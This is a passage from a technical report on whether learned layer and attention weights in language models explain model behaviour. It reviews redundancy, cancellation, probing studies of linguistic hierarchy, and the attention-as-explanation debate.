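When two layers carry similar information, different weightings can work about equally well, and the starting point, a penalty on uneven weights or chance may decide between them. This could be part of why ELMo's freely learned weights did only slightly better than nearly equal ones. The weights can still be meaningful, because a probe might rely on the small difference between two similar layers. But because of the redundancy, one should check whether the weights stay the same when training is repeated with a different random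 seed.

Redundancy can also make a heavily used part of the network look unimportant. Five nearly identical hidden states, each with a weight of 0.2, together contribute about as much as one of them would with a weight of 1.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, report an apparent effect of redundancy inside language models. They trained 28-layer models from scratch with two kinds of depth routing. They say one used cumulative hidden states as its sources and the other used layer updates, which they call "deltas". With cumulative states, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers, which they call routing collapse, while with updates it stayed near 0.6. Averaged over all layers, the largest weight was 0.35 with cumulative states and 0.62 with updates.

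Their explanation is that neighboring hidden states are so similar that they match a layer's query almost equally well and so get almost equal weights. This is plausible, and it follows from the algebra if the query isn't especially sensitive to the small differences between those states. The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears from the numbers.

Luo and colleagues' version with updates adds the weighted sum to the ordinary running total, while their other version replaces the running total with the weighted sum. The sharper weights could therefore come from using updates or from keeping the running total. Keeping the running total also makes the weights look more selective than the layer's input is. The running total already includes every update with a weight of 1, so an update with a routing weight of 0.6 has a total weight of 1.6, and one with a routing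 weight near zero still has about 1, which is a fairly mild difference.

A largest weight of 0.2 is also not very close to uniform, although Luo and colleagues call it "near-uniform". With 28 sources, equal weights would be about 0.036, so the largest weight is more than five times that.

There is also some doubt about what the cumulative version tests. Luo and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Attention Residuals because, they say, the original code was not public. The Kimi Team's equations use layer updates or sums over blocks as sources, not cumulative hidden states. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method the same way. So do the equations in *Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), although its survey of related work repeats the claim that the method uses cumulative states. In a later paper, *Multi-Head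 Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) themselves describe each source after the embedding as the raw output of one attention or MLP part.

In *Delta Attention Residuals*, the pseudocode for the original method restarts the running sum at every block boundary. The 28-layer model had one layer per block, so if the experiment followed this pseudocode, each source after the embedding was a single layer's update, not a running total. In that case, the redundancy of running totals could not explain the low weights.

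It isn't clear that the original method performs badly, either. Luo and colleagues' implementation, at about a billion parameters, had a perplexity of 31.8, compared with 29.7 for an ordinary transformer (lower is better). But the Kimi Team found improvements over an ordinary transformer at every size it tested. In the later paper on multi-head routing, the single-query version beat an ordinary transformer of similar size on one body of text and did worse on another. The runs on the second also started from random queries instead of zeros, which may partly explain the worse result.

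So the experiment doesn't establish that Attention Residuals has routing collapse. The more general warning about redundancy still holds, because similar sources can make weights spread out or shift, whether or not this happens in Attention Residuals.

### Vectors that cancel

Vectors have directions, so two large contributions can oppose each other. Suppose three layers have the vectors $A = (10, 0)$, $B = (-10, 1)$ and $C = (0, 8)$, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

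$$0.4\,A + 0.4\,B + 0.2\,C = (4, 0) + (-4, 0.4) + (0, 1.6) = (0, 2).$$

$A$ and $B$ have 80% of the weight and the longest vectors, but they almost cancel each other. $C$ has the smallest weight and supplies 1.6 of the 2.0 that remains. Something similar could happen in a real transformer if one layer deletes what another added, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion.

Some architectures, such as MUDDFormer, also allow negative weights. With weights of $-1$ on the hidden state after layer 2 and $1$ on the hidden state after layer 3, everything the two have in common cancels and only layer 3's update is left. The first two layers then affect the sum only indirectly, by shaping the input to layer 3, although someone looking at the size of the weights would think that the network relies equally on both hidden states.

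Canceled vectors still matter. Removing $A$ from the example above without changing the other weights would change the sum from $(0, 2)$ to $(-4, 2)$. $A$ adds nothing in the direction of the final sum, but it offsets $B$. A measure of what each vector adds in that direction can therefore give a very different result from an ablation, even when both are correct.

### What a better measure would include

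A similar problem arises with ordinary attention, which takes a weighted sum over tokens instead of layers. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that analyzing attention weights alone ignores the vectors they multiply, and proposes measuring the norm of each weighted vector. For layers, this would be $s_k \lVert h_k \rVert$, which solves the problem of scale. If a layer's vectors double in length and its weight halves relative to the other layers' weights, its weighted norm stays the same relative to theirs.

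The weighted norm doesn't account for cancellation, because it ignores direction. To include direction, let $y$ be the weighted sum and $\theta_k$ the angle between $h_k$ and $y$. Layer $k$'s share of the sum is then

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{s_k\, h_k \cdot y}{y \cdot y} = \frac{s_k \,\lVert h_k \rVert \cos\theta_k}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

The shares always add up to 100%, and a layer that works against the sum has a negative share. In the example with cancellation, the three measures come out as follows:

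| Vector | Weight | Norm after weighting | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (10, 0)$ | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0% |
| $B = (-10, 1)$ | 0.4 | 4.0 | 20% |
| $C = (0, 8)$ | 0.2 | 1.6 | 80% |

This still leaves the problem of overlap, because one has to decide whether to divide the sum among hidden states or among updates. Take the small network from earlier in this report, with an embedding of $(1, 0)$ and updates of $(1, 2)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on its hidden states give a sum of $(0.6, 3.6)$, which one can divide in two ways:

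| Source | Weight on hidden state | Share | Weight on update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 4.5% |
| Layer 1 | 0.1 | 6.3% | 1.0 | 58.6% |
| Layer 2 | 0.2 | 18.0% | 0.9 | 24.3% |
| Layer 3 | 0.7 | 75.7% | 0.7 | 12.6% |

The hidden state after layer 3 accounts for about three quarters of the sum, but layer 3's own update accounts for only about an eighth. Most of that hidden state's contribution comes from layer 1's update.

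The share also depends on treating the whole sum as what needs explaining, which may not be right. Suppose the next step is a classifier that uses only the first of the two numbers. The embedding and layer 1 each contribute 1 to that number, layer 2 contributes nothing and layer 3's update contributes $-1.4$, for a total of 0.6. Layer 3 now has the largest effect of any layer, and it lowers the result. If the classifier is linear, one can account for this by measuring each vector along the direction the classifier uses. If the next step is instead a transformer layer, which isn't linear, the relevant direction changes with the input, so any such measure is an approximation that holds only near that input.

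## Whether a layer corresponds to a level of linguistic abstraction

Suppose someone could measure perfectly how much a model relies on layer 9. To conclude that the model relies on syntax, they would also need to know that layer 9 is a syntax layer. This inference depends on the third premise, that a layer corresponds to a level of abstraction.

A label such as "syntax" could describe either layer 9's hidden state or its update. Syntax might be easy to decode from the hidden state because layers 2 and 3 computed it, while layer 9 does something else. Most probing studies label hidden states. Even if their labels are correct, they may not apply to weights on updates, such as those in Attention Residuals.

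### The case for an order by depth

Much of the support for an order of layers by abstraction dates from 2019. One source is the BERT pipeline study. Another is *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, in which Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained classifiers on each layer of BERT for ten tasks. They concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

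Later work supports parts of this. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to detect, the most common answer was the middle layers. There is also evidence from sentences with something wrong in them. According to *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), errors of grammar and word form typically register as surprising in earlier layers than errors of meaning do. (Violations of common sense often don't register in any intermediate layer, so the sequence has no clear top.)

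This evidence is narrower than you would expect from the number of studies. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in Graichen and colleagues' database, and BERT plus its variants for 58%. Researchers also draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. And the studies typically describe the middle layers as encoding syntax more strongly than other layers, not as the only layers that encode it. That is enough for an engineer choosing one layer for a parser, but inferring from a layer's weight that a model uses syntax requires something close to syntax being encoded only in that layer.

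### Re-testing the order in BERT

Niu and colleagues checked how well the results of Jawahar and colleagues fit the conclusion drawn from them. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree and is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. One ranking put the tasks in the supposed order (surface, then syntax, then semantics), and the other ordered them by the layer where each task's classifier did best.

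Across all ten tasks, tau was 0.596, a moderate agreement. Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.269. Performance was best in layers 6 to 9 for all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks. So these results separate surface tasks from the rest, but do little to separate syntax from semantics.

The best layer can also be close to arbitrary. Niu and colleagues point out that accuracy in identifying a sentence's tense differs by at most 0.3 percentage points across the middle and upper layers, from 6 to 11. They also agreed with a reviewer that tense and the number of the subject are arguably matters of grammar rather than semantics. Moving a few tasks between these categories could change their apparent order in BERT without any change to the model.

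They then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns for each sentence how much to weight each layer and token position. It gave a similar result, with a tau of 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The preferred layer also varied a lot between sentences within one task, and the amount of variation depended on the random seed. GridLoc also learns layer weights, so the problems of scale and overlap apply to it too. But it is more credible on this point because it agrees with the accuracy results, which involve no layer weights.

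Niu and colleagues suggest that the data fit another account equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread most evenly. They don't establish this account either, but argue that the existing evidence isn't enough to decide between the two.

### What the probe contributes

High accuracy at some layer can mean that the layer represents a property well, or that the probe itself learned the task. For example, a part-of-speech probe that can recognize individual words could memorize that "vase" is a noun and "the" a determiner. It would then score well on any layer from which word identity is easy to recover, even if that layer doesn't represent nouns as a category.

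*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task to measure how well a probe can memorize labels. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "vase" might always be 7. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only do well by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe on one layer scores 97% on the real task and 85% on the control task, its selectivity is 12 points. A probe on another layer that scores 96% and 65% has a selectivity of 31 points, despite its lower accuracy on the real task.

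ELMo's first LSTM layer had seemed to be the part-of-speech layer because probes were slightly more accurate there than on the second. But Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. So which layer better represents part of speech depends on the measure, even for the simplest task in the hierarchy and a model with only two LSTM layers.

Selectivity may not be the right measure, though. If word identity is easy to recover from a layer, a probe will do well on control tasks, which lowers the layer's selectivity even if it also represents parts of speech well. So a ranking of layers by accuracy partly reflects how easily a probe can memorize words from each layer.

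Description-length probing, which produced the compression scores given earlier for XLNet, takes a different approach. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for a dataset when they already have the hidden states. Without using those states, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. With them, one can train a probe on a small first portion of the data, use its predictions to encode the next portion more cheaply, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total number of bits is the description length, and

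$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{description length}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for them in bits, so the measure rewards a layer for making the task easy to learn as well as for good final accuracy.

Fayyaz and colleagues used this method on grammatical dependencies with 49 possible labels. Sending each label directly takes about 5.6 bits. Using BERT's embedding layer reduces this to 0.94 bits, a compression of 5.99, and using layer 8 reduces it to 0.37 bits, a compression of 15.25.

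### The same layer number in different models

Fayyaz and colleagues compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is a relative of BERT that learns to detect which words in a text have been replaced, instead of filling in missing ones. Compression peaked at these layers:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
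| Entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Coreference peaks last in all three models (tied with entities in BERT), as expected under the pipeline account. But semantic roles peak before dependencies in all three, the reverse of the expected order. Neither result is strong evidence, because the curves are nearly flat around their peaks. For semantic roles in BERT, compression is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8. In XLNet, coreference peaks at layer 9, but its compression stays between 3.92 and 3.97 from layer 5 to layer 9.

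The differences between models are larger. At the top layer, compression for dependencies is 13.6 in ELECTRA and 7.3 in XLNet, though both models have 12 layers of the same width. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objectives explain the gap. BERT and XLNet recover particular words at the end, which is a surface task, whereas ELECTRA judges whether a word has been replaced, which depends more on context. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, since there is only one model per objective and the models differ in other ways.

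Further training can also change how well a layer encodes a given kind of linguistic information. After Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compression for dependencies at XLNet's top layer fell from 7.3 to 3.1, and BERT's peak moved from layer 8 to layer 7. A layer's label therefore applies to a particular trained model, and anyone who fine-tunes that model should check the label again.

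### Where information first becomes available

These results all concern the layer where a property is easiest to decode. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that this is the wrong layer to look at if one takes the pipeline idea seriously. In a traditional pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger is the component that adds the tags, no matter how many later components pass them on.

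They therefore measured local information gain, which is how much a probe improves from one layer to the next. In their main version, the probe for layer $i$ receives that layer and the one before it:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{i-1}).$$

Because the previous layer is included, a layer that drops some old information still gets credit for the new information it adds. Negative gains are then set to zero, and each layer's gain is expressed as a share of the total. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 10, 3 and 1 points, layer 1 supplies 71% of the gain, even though accuracy may keep rising until layer 3.

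Kunz and Kuhlmann tested two pairs of tasks on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. In each pair, one task should come later than the other:

- A word's most common part of speech should come before an uncommon one. "Run" as a noun should take more context to recognize than "run" as a verb.
- A word's parent in the grammatical tree (the word it depends on) should come before its grandparent.

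Ordinary accuracy peaked in the expected order for the part-of-speech pair, at layer 3.6 on average for common tags and layer 6.1 for uncommon ones. The order reversed for local gain, which was largest at layer 2.1 on average for common tags and layer 1.3 for uncommon ones. This makes some sense, because a probe can guess common tags from the word alone, while uncommon tags need context, which layer 1 is the first to provide.

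Ordinary accuracy also peaked slightly earlier for parents than for grandparents, as expected, at layers 6.1 and 6.7 on average. The largest local gain came at about the same layer for both. Local gain showed the expected order only in the share supplied by the first three layers, which was 67% for parents and 61% for grandparents.

The early layers contributed the most throughout. On average, the first three of 12 supplied 61% to 77% of the gain, depending on the task. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that matter most for these tasks may be surprisingly shallow. However, no version of the share-based comparison gave the same order in all seven models, so the method doesn't yield more reliable labels. It mainly shows that the answer to where syntax is depends on whether one asks about the hidden state or about what a layer adds.

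### Larger decoder models

BERT reads text in both directions, but most current language models are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) points out that descriptions of these models often assume a hierarchy of layers, though most of the layer-by-layer evidence for it comes from older models.

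In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five decoders with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe where the states lie. Points along a curved wire in a room, for example, have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of 1. The hidden states in these models have 4,096 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension in the tens.

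In every model, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak and then fell. In four of the five, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, and it was absent in untrained models, so it seems to reflect learned processing of language.

They also trained probes on each layer. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words got worse through the peak, while probes for scrambled word order, incoherent words and implausible order of events were at or near their best accuracy there. These results support a transition from surface information to something more abstract. They give little support to separate layers for syntax and semantics, because the syntactic and semantic tasks both improved during the peak.

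Once these probes reached their best accuracy, they mostly kept it at later layers, as one would expect of a running total. A high weight on a late hidden state is therefore compatible with using almost any level of abstraction.

The later layers also don't simply become more abstract. Cheng and colleagues found that information about particular words became easier to decode again after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the identity of the current token. It is easy to decode in the early layers and harder in the middle ones, then becomes somewhat easier again before getting harder near the end.

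Some information doesn't follow this pattern. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), inflection (such as whether a verb is in the past tense) stays accessible at all depths.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose that a model first composes an abstract representation and then uses it to predict the next word. They used each layer to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. The layers that did this best tended to have the highest intrinsic dimension. In OPT-1.3B, the best layer was 17, and the error in next-word predictions read from each layer also began to fall sharply there. The change was more gradual in Pythia. They also found that training compresses the first phase into fewer layers, so a layer's role can change during training.

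This is a problem for any summary that treats depth as a scale of abstraction. If a 32-layer model has half its weight on layer 2 and half on layer 30, its center of gravity is layer 16. That is in the middle of the abstract phase for most of these models, although layers 2 and 30 may both have more to do with particular words.

### Transformers trained on a known grammar

With natural language, researchers have to argue about what the levels are. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this by generating text from an artificial grammar whose levels are known exactly. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and in each of three rounds every symbol expands into two or three others, which gives a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The transformer has to predict the last token from the others, and it never sees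 the symbols from earlier rounds.

The best possible predictor for such a grammar uses the inside-outside algorithm. The inside pass works upward from the tokens and computes how likely each stretch of text is under each possible symbol. Because short stretches are ambiguous, it also finds phrases that aren't there. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to rule these out. For example, after "the keys to the cabinet", a prediction based on the nearest noun, "cabinet", would be "is", but the structure of the whole phrase requires "are".

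Parley first trained a three-layer transformer on sentences whose trees all had the same shape. The layers corresponded almost exactly to the levels of the grammar. After layer 1, a probe could predict the last token as well as the first level of grammar allows, after layer 2 as well as two levels allow, and after layer 3 as well as all three allow.

The correspondence disappeared when the trees varied in shape, which is closer to natural language. In transformers with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbol that Parley probed for became decodable by about the middle of the network. It remained decodable in the second half, while those layers gradually improved the prediction of the token.

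The experiment is small and artificial. Parley tested the models only on predicting the last token, and probes can't show that the models literally run the inside-outside algorithm. But the data come from a strict hierarchy, so the experiment is close to a best case for the idea that layers match levels. Even so, levels matched layers one to one only when the shape of the tree never changed. The layer where a level appeared also depended on the size of the network, since the middle is around layer 3 in one model and layer 6 in the other.

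The studies support broad, overlapping stages better than a strict pipeline or a completely even spread. Surface information tends to give way to more abstract information, and decoders then shift toward predicting the next token. Within the abstract stage, syntax and semantics are only weakly ordered, and the order depends on the model and the measure. It can be reasonable to say that layer 9 is in the part of a particular model where abstract information is easy to decode, but usually not to call it "the syntax layer".

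### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

Even a correct label of this kind describes only what a probe can find, which can be far from what the model does. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) shows this by comparing sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary would leave, with "John promised Mary to leave", where John would. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

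On sentences of the "promised" kind, Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the correct paraphrase 58% of the time, barely better than guessing, although a linear probe on its hidden states identified the right person every time. On sentences of the "told" kind, the model chose correctly 96% of the time. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but the model's answers look more like the result of a shortcut.

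The test is small, with only 24 sentences of each kind across three languages. The probe's score is also optimistic because it is the best over all layers and several combinations of tokens. But the gap is large, and its direction means that someone who found a high weight on the probe's best layer would be wrong to conclude that the model had identified who was leaving and used that to answer.

Graichen and colleagues' review suggests that the problem is common. Models handle some grammatical phenomena much better than others, yet probes succeed about equally often on all of them. Only 19% of the work they reviewed intervenes on the model, which is necessary to find out whether the model uses the information that probes detect.

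Amnesic probing is one such intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to detect a property such as part of speech in BERT's hidden states, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a linear classifier could no longer detect the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on it. Removing a direction can also remove other information that shares it, and nonlinear traces of the property may survive. Still, the method directly tests whether the model uses a property, which a probe's accuracy doesn't.

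Different interventions can also point to different layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied facts instead of grammar. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the input, restores the original hidden state at one layer, and checks whether the model recovers the right answer. The tracing results gave essentially no indication of which layer was best to edit in order to change the fact. Both methods intervene on the model, so the difference between correlation and cause doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Restoring a hidden state at a layer and rewriting that layer's parameters are different interventions, and the best layer for one needn't be the best for the other.

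### Labels from 2019 on models from 2026

Researchers still apply the old labels to new models. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of a layer's many subnetworks, called experts. In the deepest layers, Hebrew tokens were concentrated in far fewer experts than English tokens were. To explain this, they describe the deepest layers as performing "the most abstract and language-specific computations" and cite Tenney and colleagues' BERT study.

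That study can't support the description because it examined only English text in BERT, which has a different training objective and at most half as many layers as these models. The evidence from decoders suggests that the last layers are partly devoted to choosing the next token, which would also make them specific to a language, but not because they handle more abstract information. Bar Joseph and colleagues themselves cite earlier work showing that models route different languages most similarly in the middle layers and less similarly in the first and last ones, as one would expect if the middle layers were the most abstract.

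Their measurements don't depend on the label. Hebrew tokens are concentrated in fewer experts in the last layers, and further training on Hebrew reduces this. But if those layers mostly produce Hebrew words, the concentration may reflect a problem with output vocabulary more than a lack of abstract representations. The routing data alone can't distinguish the two.

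## What the dispute over attention as explanation implies for layer weights

Researchers have already debated whether attention weights explain a model's behavior. These learned weights set how much a model draws on each word of a text, and by 2019 many papers presented heatmaps of these weights as showing which words led to a prediction. Critics then tested whether the predictions depended on those words. The fourth premise of the inference from layer weights makes the same assumption about layers, that behavior depends on the weighted route.

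Most of the models in the dispute are small classifiers. A bidirectional LSTM produces a vector for each word, a softmax gives each vector a weight, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum. The formula is the same as for a scalar mix, except that these classifiers compute new weights for every text.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained attention models on sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and entailment. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

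Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. A gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a slight change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. With the LSTM, the average agreement between attention and gradients (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the agreement because it can put information from any word into the vector for any other. A high weight on the vector for "waste" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

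They also changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but barely change the prediction (by at most 0.01 for classification). For the film review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave practically the same result. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. The divergence between the adversarial and original weights was often close to this maximum.

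The clearest exception was medical records in which the model detected diabetes. Shuffling the weights for these records changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. So even in the paper that started the dispute, the answer depended on the task and the input.

### Erasing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention shows which of the vectors it receives are important, not which of the original words are. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. In the main version, one attention layer weights the words in each sentence and another weights the sentences. They set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

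For each text, the researchers erased the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random other sentence. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision. In another 8% to 12%, only erasing the top sentence changed it. It was much rarer for only the random erasure to change it. The weights therefore carry some information about importance, but the model usually didn't need its top sentence, partly because several sentences in a text can point to the same topic.

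They also erased items one after another until the decision changed. If the weights rank items by importance, erasing the highest-weighted items first should change the decision after few erasures. But in all 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the suspicion about the LSTM, since a weight is easier to interpret when its vector contains only one word's information.

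### Adversaries trained as whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the adversarial weights were too easy to find. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce them. Reviews in the film dataset average 179 tokens, each with its own weight, which leaves a lot of freedom to find weights that yield the same single number.

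Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original models' predictions on all texts, with attention weights as different from the originals' as possible. This was harder, but on all four datasets the adversarial models could predict about as well as the originals (F1 within 0.01) with an average divergence in attention weights of 0.41 to 0.51.

They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by fixing the weights to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. They argue that if equal weights do just as well, there is no point in using the learned ones as an explanation or in attacking them.

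Another check was to train eight models that differed only in their random seed. The attention weights hardly varied between models on short film-review sentences. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much that very different adversarial weights are less surprising.

Their last test transplanted the weights into a simpler model, which processes each word without access to its neighbors. If attention picks out important words, its weights should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores for sentiment (SST and IMDb) and the two medical tasks:

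| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the adversarial ones did worse than equal weights on both sentiment tasks. This is good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary. But the adversaries in this table are more extreme than the ones with divergences of 0.41 to 0.51, and the diabetes adversary was a worse classifier than the original, with an F1 of 0.690. The IMDb result is the most convincing because that adversary predicted as well as the original (0.905), yet its weights worked poorly in the simple model.

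### Where the dispute stands

The two sides mostly agree about the results but disagree about what an explanation has to do, and each test depends on an assumption about that. Jacovi and Goldberg identify some of these assumptions. Refuting an explanation with an adversarial model assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which may be false. If two models reach the same predictions in different ways, their attention weights could differ and still correctly explain each model. Erasure tests assume that parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg endorse neither assumption.

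Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the need for attention-based explanations, since saliency methods are designed to show developers which input words mattered for a prediction. One such method multiplies the gradient for each word by its embedding. The result reflects the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step, and computing it requires only one additional backward pass. They still think the role of attention is worth studying for its own sake. They also point out that most of the dispute concerns text classification, where random weights do little harm, while in translation, replacing the weights with equal ones degrades performance substantially.

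According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), whether attention provides an explanation is still contested. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal, useful for forming hypotheses that researchers then have to test by intervention.

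A number-theory example shows why this testing is necessary. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer reads a sequence of numbers and gives the most attention to positions 11 and 13. The researchers then used activation patching, which replaces internal values and measures the effect on the output. Position 31 had the largest effect, although it received almost no attention, and position 11 wasn't in the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which ones.

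### The same tests for layer weights

All of these tests can be adapted to layers:

| Test of attention | Version for layer weights | What it means if the weights fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with gradients | Compare the ranking of layers by weight with their ranking by effect on the output | A larger weight doesn't indicate a larger influence |
| Shuffling | Reassign the weights to layers at random | The output hardly depends on which layer has which weight |
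| Adversarial weights | Search for very different weights that preserve the output | The output doesn't single out these weights |
| Erasure | Set the top layer's weight to zero and rescale the rest | The model doesn't need that direct route |
| Equal weights | Train with all layer weights fixed and equal | The learned weights add little that needs explaining |
| Random seeds | Repeat the training and compare the weights | The weights partly reflect chance |
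| Transplant | Freeze the weights in a simpler probe or network | The weights may suit only the model that learned them |

The equal-weights test has the most evidence. ELMo's freely learned weights beat nearly equal ones by only 0.2 points, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard there was little to explain. Depth routing does better on this test. As González-Martínez and colleagues note, an ordinary transformer gives every earlier layer the same weight, so it is essentially the equal-weights version of Attention Residuals. (Softmax weights average the layers instead of summing them, but each layer normalizes its input, which removes the difference.) The comparisons described earlier mostly favored depth routing over ordinary transformers, so the learned weights seem to be useful, but the comparisons don't show which weights the model needs.

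Equal weights are also a useful baseline for reading charts of learned weights. Suppose four layers each spread their weight equally over the embedding and all earlier updates. The embedding gets a weight of 1 from layer 1, 1/2 from layer 2, 1/3 from layer 3 and 1/4 from layer 4, for a total of 52% of all the weight. Layer 3's update, which only layer 4 can use, gets 6%. A chart of these totals would seem to show a strong bias toward the embedding, even though each layer weights its inputs equally.

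*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) corrects for this in a design where layers read outputs from an earlier pass through the network. Each layer can read outputs from its own depth or deeper, so deeper outputs are available to more layers. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, equal weights would give an average source depth of 0.70. The learned weights give 0.55, so they favor shallower outputs than equal weights would, even though the average is still slightly above the middle of the network.

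The evidence on random seeds is thinner. The seed affected Niu and colleagues' GridLoc probe. For weights inside language models, *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) trained the same model with five seeds. (Hyper-Connections keep several running totals in parallel and learn how to mix them.) The final losses differed by at most about 0.003, which shows that training is stable. Different weights can give the same loss, so testing whether the mixing weights also agree would require comparing them directly.

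The closest thing to a shuffling test comes from image classifiers that use Attention Residuals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tests whether a model's depth-routing weights help a probe judge the model's uncertainty, beyond what the model's outputs already show. Probes did better with the real weights than with random noise in three of four groups of models, but they didn't do better with the real weights than with shuffled ones in any group. The shuffled weights therefore still contained whatever helped the probes, so comparing layer weights only with noise can mislead. However, the shuffling changed what the probe received, not what the classifier computed, so it doesn't show whether the classifier needed its weights to be in the right places.

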